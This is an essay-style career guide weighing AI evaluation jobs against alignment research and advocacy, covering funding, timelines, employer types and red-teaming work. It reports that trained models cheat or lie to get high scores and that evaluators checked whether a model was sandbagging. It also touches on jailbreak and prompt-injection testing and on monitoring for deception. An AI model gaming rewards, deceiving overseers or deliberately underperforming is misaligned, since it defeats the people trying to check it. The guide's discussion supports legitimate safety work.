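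In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the related complaint that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organizations belong to a network that grew with money from effective altruists. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and later ran the AI program at a philanthropic organization. Bak-Coleman regards claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as the work of cranks, and so would presumably reject the assumption behind all of these rankings. A job seeker who wants a second opinion may need to ask someone outside the network, though that person may be wrong about the risks.

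The money also depends on the success of the companies that evaluators test. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of donations was waiting for two companies to list their shares. Anthropic had done so by late November, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). Chen asked how likely the leading companies were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that some of the field's existing donors are also heavily invested in AI. So an evaluator whose employer refuses money from AI companies could still lose their job if those companies' shares fell.

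### How much time is left

People who expect very powerful AI soon tend to favor work that can have a quick effect. In 2023, 80,000 Hours thought AI might transform society by the end of the 2030s, and told readers that a good PhD was usually worth the delay. In 2025, it decided to focus on advanced AI, a decision it called a bet that might not pay off (*80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus*). Now Rodriguez thinks 2027 could be the last year most people can make a difference.

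A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that each year there is a chance $h$ that the most important decisions about AI get made for good, after which neither evaluation nor alignment research can help. A person who starts an evaluation job now can expect $1/h$ useful years. If the same person first trains for two years to become an alignment researcher, the expected number of useful years is multiplied by

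$$(1-h)^2$$

With $h$ at 10%, training takes up 19% of the useful years, so alignment research would be the better choice if it did at least 1.23 times as much good per year as evaluation work. With $h$ at 50%, it would have to do four times as much.

However, this is an argument for starting soon, so it favors evaluation only for people who could start there sooner than in other work. Short timelines also count against some evaluation work. If Rodriguez is right that the point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months, a new test that regulators adopt in 2029 might be too late to help. Irving expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years but still chose to found an alignment organization.

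Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, thinks transformative AI is probably about a decade away and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said that AI might outperform people at most tasks in a couple of years or in a few decades, and that people should plan their careers according to which seems likely. The head of grantmaking at Coefficient Giving now leans toward earlier dates because of rapid progress, AI companies' revenue and daily experience of using AI, but believes most of the funder's projects would be worthwhile even if AI took much longer.

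### Does evidence make anyone act?

The analyst who counted the 2024 grants worried less about the percentages than about companies building frightening AI systems even after evaluators had given the world an excellent understanding of how and when such systems emerge. The Open Philanthropy grantmaker agreed that evaluations don't create new ways of making AI safer, but thought they could make people more willing to use existing ones, particularly when safeguards cost money, and to invest more in safety, by showing what models can do and how quickly they are improving.

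The grantmaker and Rodriguez could each cite the Astra release. OpenAI slowed its work and added safeguards after its own tests, as the grantmaker would have hoped. But Rodriguez points out that OpenAI then released Astra even though tests couldn't prove it was safe, and she concludes that competition prevents companies from policing themselves.

Wiblin thinks accidents are more persuasive than tests. He expects that a real slowdown will require another shock at least as bad as the Hugging Face attacks, and that governments will then turn to whatever proposals are ready. He wants one of those proposals to be for government auditors inside the companies. On this view, evaluators mainly need to prepare something a legislature can adopt quickly.

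He supports public pressure for a different reason. AI companies compete fiercely for talented staff, so they want to look responsible, and he thinks objections from employees, journalists and campaigners have achieved a lot with little effort. Evaluators can help by providing facts that are hard to dispute, but other people have to use those facts to press the companies.

Founders Pledge is more confident than Nadeau that governments will act, and thinks their testing bodies mainly lack people and methods. Someone who agrees will rank evaluation highly, because the customer already exists and has legal power. Nadeau wants founders to explain who will use their findings. He says that even after good research, someone still has to change a decision or adopt a safeguard because of it.

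### Can researchers solve alignment?

People value evaluation more if they think researchers can fix the problems it finds. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah is fairly hopeful in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He thinks most of the alarming lab results so far don't much resemble the real fear, a competent AI pursuing an ambitious goal of its own. He also expects to see problems coming, and believes researchers can already make progress on overseeing systems smarter than people. Models might behave differently once they are powerful enough to take over. But if Shah is mostly right, evaluators could find faults in each generation of models while those faults are still manageable, and researchers could fix them.

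Irving is less sure that the cycle will last. He told Reed (2026) that the leading companies have broadly similar plans: give models a good character, use AIs to supervise other AIs, and watch for signs of deception. He thinks this might work, but says nobody has a strong argument that it will. People can usually judge and correct a model's work now, but he expects this to change once models pass human level. Models will then increasingly provide the feedback that trains their successors, and people may no longer be able to tell when that feedback is wrong.

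A human evaluator would have the same difficulty marking the answers. This gives someone who shares Irving's view a reason to prefer research on methods that would still work beyond that point, and may help explain why he left a testing institute. Evaluation still has value in the meantime, because if nobody knows whether the companies' plans work, it would be extremely useful to find out early that one is failing.

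Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing body, is more pessimistic about the near future. In lectures in November 2026, he argued that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them, and that penalizing them sometimes leads them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks that none of the available fixes is reliable yet and that companies should probably slow down now. For someone who agrees with him, the most valuable evaluations would be those that persuade governments to allow more time.

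### Is a ban achievable?

If governments could soon ban superintelligence, helping to win the ban might do more good than testing models. Alfour's advice to evaluators to become campaigners depends heavily on a ban being possible soon. Ord also believes that a ban and a treaty between the US and China are possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published a plan in which the two countries make a verified deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

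Wiblin is sympathetic, but he doesn't think tough rules yet have the support of the 67 senators and 290 House members needed to overturn a presidential veto. This is why he puts so much hope in California. People who think a ban is out of reach for now have a stronger reason to work on evaluation, because companies will keep releasing models and someone has to check them.

Even a successful ban would create work for evaluators, though perhaps not the same ones. Tom Milton runs a British hardware laboratory developing ways to check what AI chips are used for. In its pilot, a separate server repeats a data center's calculations to confirm that the center is only running an agreed model, not training a new one. Milton estimates that about 50 engineers worldwide work on this kind of verification. If a deal came next month, he says, the only way to enforce it would be to shut data centers down.

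In *Will AI take power*, an 80,000 Hours debate between two researchers who both favor slowing down, Tom Davidson warned that a badly designed pause could let a president approve only models that served the president's own interests. He suggested making releases depend on outside auditors whom the president can't fire.

Ord would go further and immediately ban models whose reasoning people can't monitor. To enforce that, a regulator would need a reliable way to measure how much a model can do without writing its reasoning down. One of the organizations that Muehlhauser says nobody has built would do close to that job.

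## Which evaluation jobs matter most, and whom do they suit?

Evaluation jobs vary widely in purpose and pay. Runway's *Member of Technical Staff, ML Platform* (2026) advertises a job running the evaluation platform at a company that makes AI tools for creative professionals. The job pays $240,000 to $290,000 and focuses on how good the company's models are, so it would do little to reduce catastrophic risk even if done well. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000 at a nonprofit that concentrates on misalignment and the automation of AI research. Effective Altruism's *AI Red Teamer, Frontier AI Safety* describes a four-to-six-week contract to write adversarial prompts against a frontier model for $30 to $50 an hour, which comes to $12,000 at most unless the company extends the contract.

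### Four kinds of employer

The employer largely determines what an evaluator can see and who has to listen.

| Employer | Access to models | Power to act on a finding | Freedom to publish | How easy to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company team | Earliest and deepest, including records of real use | Can trigger the company's own safety rules, but leadership decides | The company decides | Many applicants, but a new hire takes time to learn internal systems |
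| Government institute | Early access if companies agree, plus any model with public weights | Usually advises; a few bodies, such as the EU AI Office, can compel | Varies by country and government | Easier for junior staff than for senior staff |
| Independent nonprofit | Anything from a public interface to a company laptop | Depends on persuasion and publicity | Usually the greatest, subject to redactions | Hard for the few people with inside access |
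| Paid contractor | A set interface for a set period | The client fixes what it chooses to fix | Probably little | Easy for general prompt writers, harder for specialists |

Evaluators who work inside AI companies are closest to the decisions about models. OpenAI's own tests helped slow its work on Astra, and no outside evaluator has clearly done anything comparable. But company evaluators give up control over what the public learns. If leadership accepts a problem, the person who found it may have few legitimate ways to tell anyone outside the company. One such job is OpenAI's *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement*, for a senior researcher who will study how AI affects people's well-being, learning and trust. The research will inform product and policy decisions and contribute to external publications "where appropriate".

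Government evaluators can do useful work even when companies deny them access, because anyone can download an open-weight model. Without needing any company's cooperation, the AI Security Institute found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A minister could conclude that restricting a closed model's hacking abilities delays public access to similar abilities by perhaps half a year.

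Nonprofits depend on companies more than their independence might suggest. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its model evaluations since 2023, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three were of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which have public weights. METR has one link to a regulator with legal power, a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss of control. The contract provides a small part of METR's income.

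How easily an employer could replace someone seems to depend as much on seniority as on the type of employer. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's job board listed eight openings. Four only invited expressions of interest, and three of the other four were for a lead or a senior engineer. An experienced engineer could have chosen between several teams, but a recent graduate might have found nothing suitable.

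### What each kind of work can change

Two people at the same employer can also have very different impact. One of the simpler jobs is to run existing tests. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release. It solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, so the tasks couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still concluded, based partly on earlier trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

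A result like this changes a decision only if the model is near a threshold, and another competent engineer could have run the same 38 tasks. Noticing what a score leaves out is harder. METR's testers saw the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended task. METR evidently doesn't regard running evaluations as junior work, since it offers nearly the same pay for it as for research. The research job, *Member of Technical Staff*, pays $285,548 to $503,116.

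Attacks on safeguards can lead to change much faster, because a company can often patch a weakness without delaying anything. A cyber red-teaming job listed on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* involves developing new jailbreak strategies and recording how the model helps with exploits and intrusions. Few people can judge whether the model's answers would help an attacker, because that takes hacking experience. Someone without that experience can still find jailbreaks, but so can many other people, and another variation on a known trick adds little. A new type of attack is worth far more, because it may force the company to redesign a safeguard.

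Another job is judging the attacks. A second listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* offers $200,000 to $400,000 for a head of evaluations at Trajectory Labs, which tests models for prompt injection (instructions hidden by an attacker in material the model reads). The head reviews red-teamers' submissions, the transcripts and the grades, and builds software to automate the checking, so one person could improve the work of dozens of contractors.

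New tests can affect more decisions than any single run of an old one. METR said it would need more hard tasks to find the limits of Mythos 5 by testing alone, so whoever builds them will help METR draw better conclusions about many later models. Such tasks are expensive, though. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing them. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* noted that several researcher-years had gone into timing people on two earlier task collections, and that the results were still incomplete. This work needs people who know a field well enough to invent a problem that takes an expert a week, and who can foresee how a model might cheat on it.

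Work on elicitation and statistics can change how existing results should be interpreted. Better scaffolding, like Project Naptime's for GPT-4 Turbo, can raise a model's score enough to move it across a threshold. Statistical choices have smaller but still important effects. When ErnestScribbler took account of people's failed attempts at METR's tasks, models' estimated time horizons rose by 28 to 47%, which would raise a published horizon of 20 hours to about 26 to 29 hours.

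ErnestScribbler did this as an outsider. The doubling time might change if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check this and had to ask METR for the data. A statistician on METR's staff could check it. Few people understand both the statistics and the models, so this may be one of the best openings for someone from another quantitative field.

Propensity studies mostly influence how a company trains its next model. They are easy to do badly, because small details of a scenario can produce the result, as the wording of the rules did in the UK institute's tests of Astra. The field particularly needs people who design experiments well and keep looking for other explanations after they get an interesting result.

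The remaining kind of work is judging a whole company's risk from inside, and METR is moving toward it. The person hired as METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* will join a frontier company for up to several weeks at a time, probably with one to four colleagues, to investigate incidents such as multi-day attacks by AI systems. Between visits, they will practice, build tools and help with hiring. METR expects these investigators' work to be a large part of its impact over the next year. By contrast, in its advertisement for researchers, METR marked the team that measures models' capabilities as "currently paused", although it published new capability results in November.

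Investigators like these can challenge a company's account of its own safety, as METR did with Anthropic's. They must be able to reconstruct events from logs, question employees who know much more than they do, and defend a conclusion in public when they can't show all the evidence. Very few people have had the chance to learn these skills, since even METR's team inside Anthropic has only six members.

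The choice is often between a high $p$ and a high $H$ in the earlier formula. A safeguard red-teamer might prompt dozens of fixes in a year, most of them small. An embedded investigator might produce two reports that change nothing, or one that leads a legislature to act. The investigator's work probably has the higher expected value for someone who can do it well, mostly because so few people could replace them. This could be wrong, because there is still little evidence that such reports change what companies do.

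### How much of the job can AI do?

AI already does much of the routine work. OpenAI automated much of its search for jailbreaks in Astra, at a volume no human team could match. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR decide that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating that would have taken people a long time to find. For ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, AI wrote practically all the code, and he and the AI developed the ideas together.

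Models have been much less successful at designing tests. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported on tasks that need judgment, including designing new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the models' designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

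But the same article reports rapid improvement. A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with models producing no useful designs at all, unless a design can pass METR's bar without being one its staff would use.

A count of useful designs can also hide progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues that if each generation of models produces better ideas, but none that a researcher would accept, the researcher may feel that nothing is changing. Suppose a design needs 80 points out of 100 to be useful, and three successive models score 30, 50 and 70. The researcher would count no useful designs from any of them, but the fourth model might produce many. So METR's result is good evidence that human designers were still needed in 2026,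 but poor evidence about whether they will be needed in 2028.

AI research as a whole has a similar split. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. But models greatly speed up some of the work. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The task had an easily measured goal, so the same models might help much less with deciding what to test.

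A rough calculation shows how this could change an evaluator's job. Suppose an evaluator spends 60% of the week writing code and running tests, and 40% deciding what to test and what the results mean. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and doesn't affect the second, the same work takes

$$\frac{0.6}{10} + 0.4 = 0.46$$

of a week. The evaluator gets through about twice as much and now spends 87% of the time on judgment. An employer would then want people with good judgment even more than before, and would have much less reason to hire someone who mainly runs tests.

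Someone choosing a job now should therefore be wary of one that is mostly running benchmarks or writing variations on known attacks, unless it clearly leads to something else. Designing tests looks safer, but models improved so much in a year that it might not stay safe for long. Inside investigations may last longer for reasons besides skill. A company has to trust the people it lets in, and a regulator will probably want a person to answer for the conclusion. Relying entirely on AI reviewers to detect sandbagging would also be unwise, since they might share the faults of the models they review.

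### Who does well at it

Hobbhahn's *A starter guide for Evals*, which Apollo Research published in late 2023, still usefully describes the habits that evaluators value. One is spending a lot of time playing with models. Hobbhahn found that this builds a sense of how a model will react, which experienced people often can't explain to newcomers. He also recommended learning to prompt models, fine-tune them and build scaffolding around them.

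Hobbhahn put great weight on a scientific attitude, because most evaluation results have several possible explanations. Good evaluators try to break their own benchmarks to find out whether the benchmarks measure the wrong thing. They also write well, since regulators and the public may have to understand the results. He didn't think a PhD was essential, though he believed most people are much better scientists after doing one.

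In 2023 he thought most progress came from doing fairly simple experiments quickly, so evaluation suited generalists who like to get things done. That advice is dated now that models can do a lot of this work. But he also suspected that the most important safety evidence might come from a few experiments designed to answer exactly the right question, perhaps after months of thought, and that seems even more likely now.

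It is a good sign of fit if someone who gets a surprising result first spends a week trying to disprove it. Someone who wants to publish it immediately will probably make mistakes that this checking would catch. People who mostly want to fix the problems they find may be happier in alignment research or engineering. Hobbhahn advised against specializing entirely in conceptual work, so someone who dislikes handling data and debugging experiments would probably do better in theory or policy. A person who finds it hard to disappoint friendly colleagues could be excellent at designing tests but poor as an embedded evaluator.

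People can find out fairly quickly whether they like the work. Hobbhahn suggests choosing one behavior, finding a crude way to measure it, making the measurement more rigorous, and then looking for its weaknesses. He thinks a project like this teaches the skills faster than general study and shows people whether they enjoy the process. Applying for a job can also help them find out. METR often uses take-home tests and an in-person trial of about two days, and generally pays candidates for both. A short red-teaming contract is another option, though it mainly shows whether someone is good at writing attacks.

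### Questions for an employer

An interview is also a chance to find out whether the work leads anywhere. A candidate could ask:

- What was the last decision that changed because of this team's findings, and who made it? A good answer names a particular fix, delay or restriction. "We inform the safety process" could describe a team that nobody listens to.
- If a model fails a test the week before launch, who hears about it, and who can stop the launch? Has this ever happened?
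- Which version of the model would I test, and for how long? Could I see its private reasoning, turn off its safeguards or train it further?
- Who can remove text from a report, and could we tell readers that they had done so? Evaluators at a company should also ask what they may tell outside evaluators, preferably in writing.
- If I disagreed with the team's conclusion, could I put my reasons on record?
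- Who else runs the same tests? If three other groups do, the candidate might suggest a different project before accepting.
- What would this team work on if its largest client or partner withdrew access tomorrow?

Contractors may not get to ask all of this, but they can at least ask whether anyone will tell them which of their attacks led to fixes. Without that feedback, they can't easily learn which attacks matter or judge whether another contract would be worth their time.
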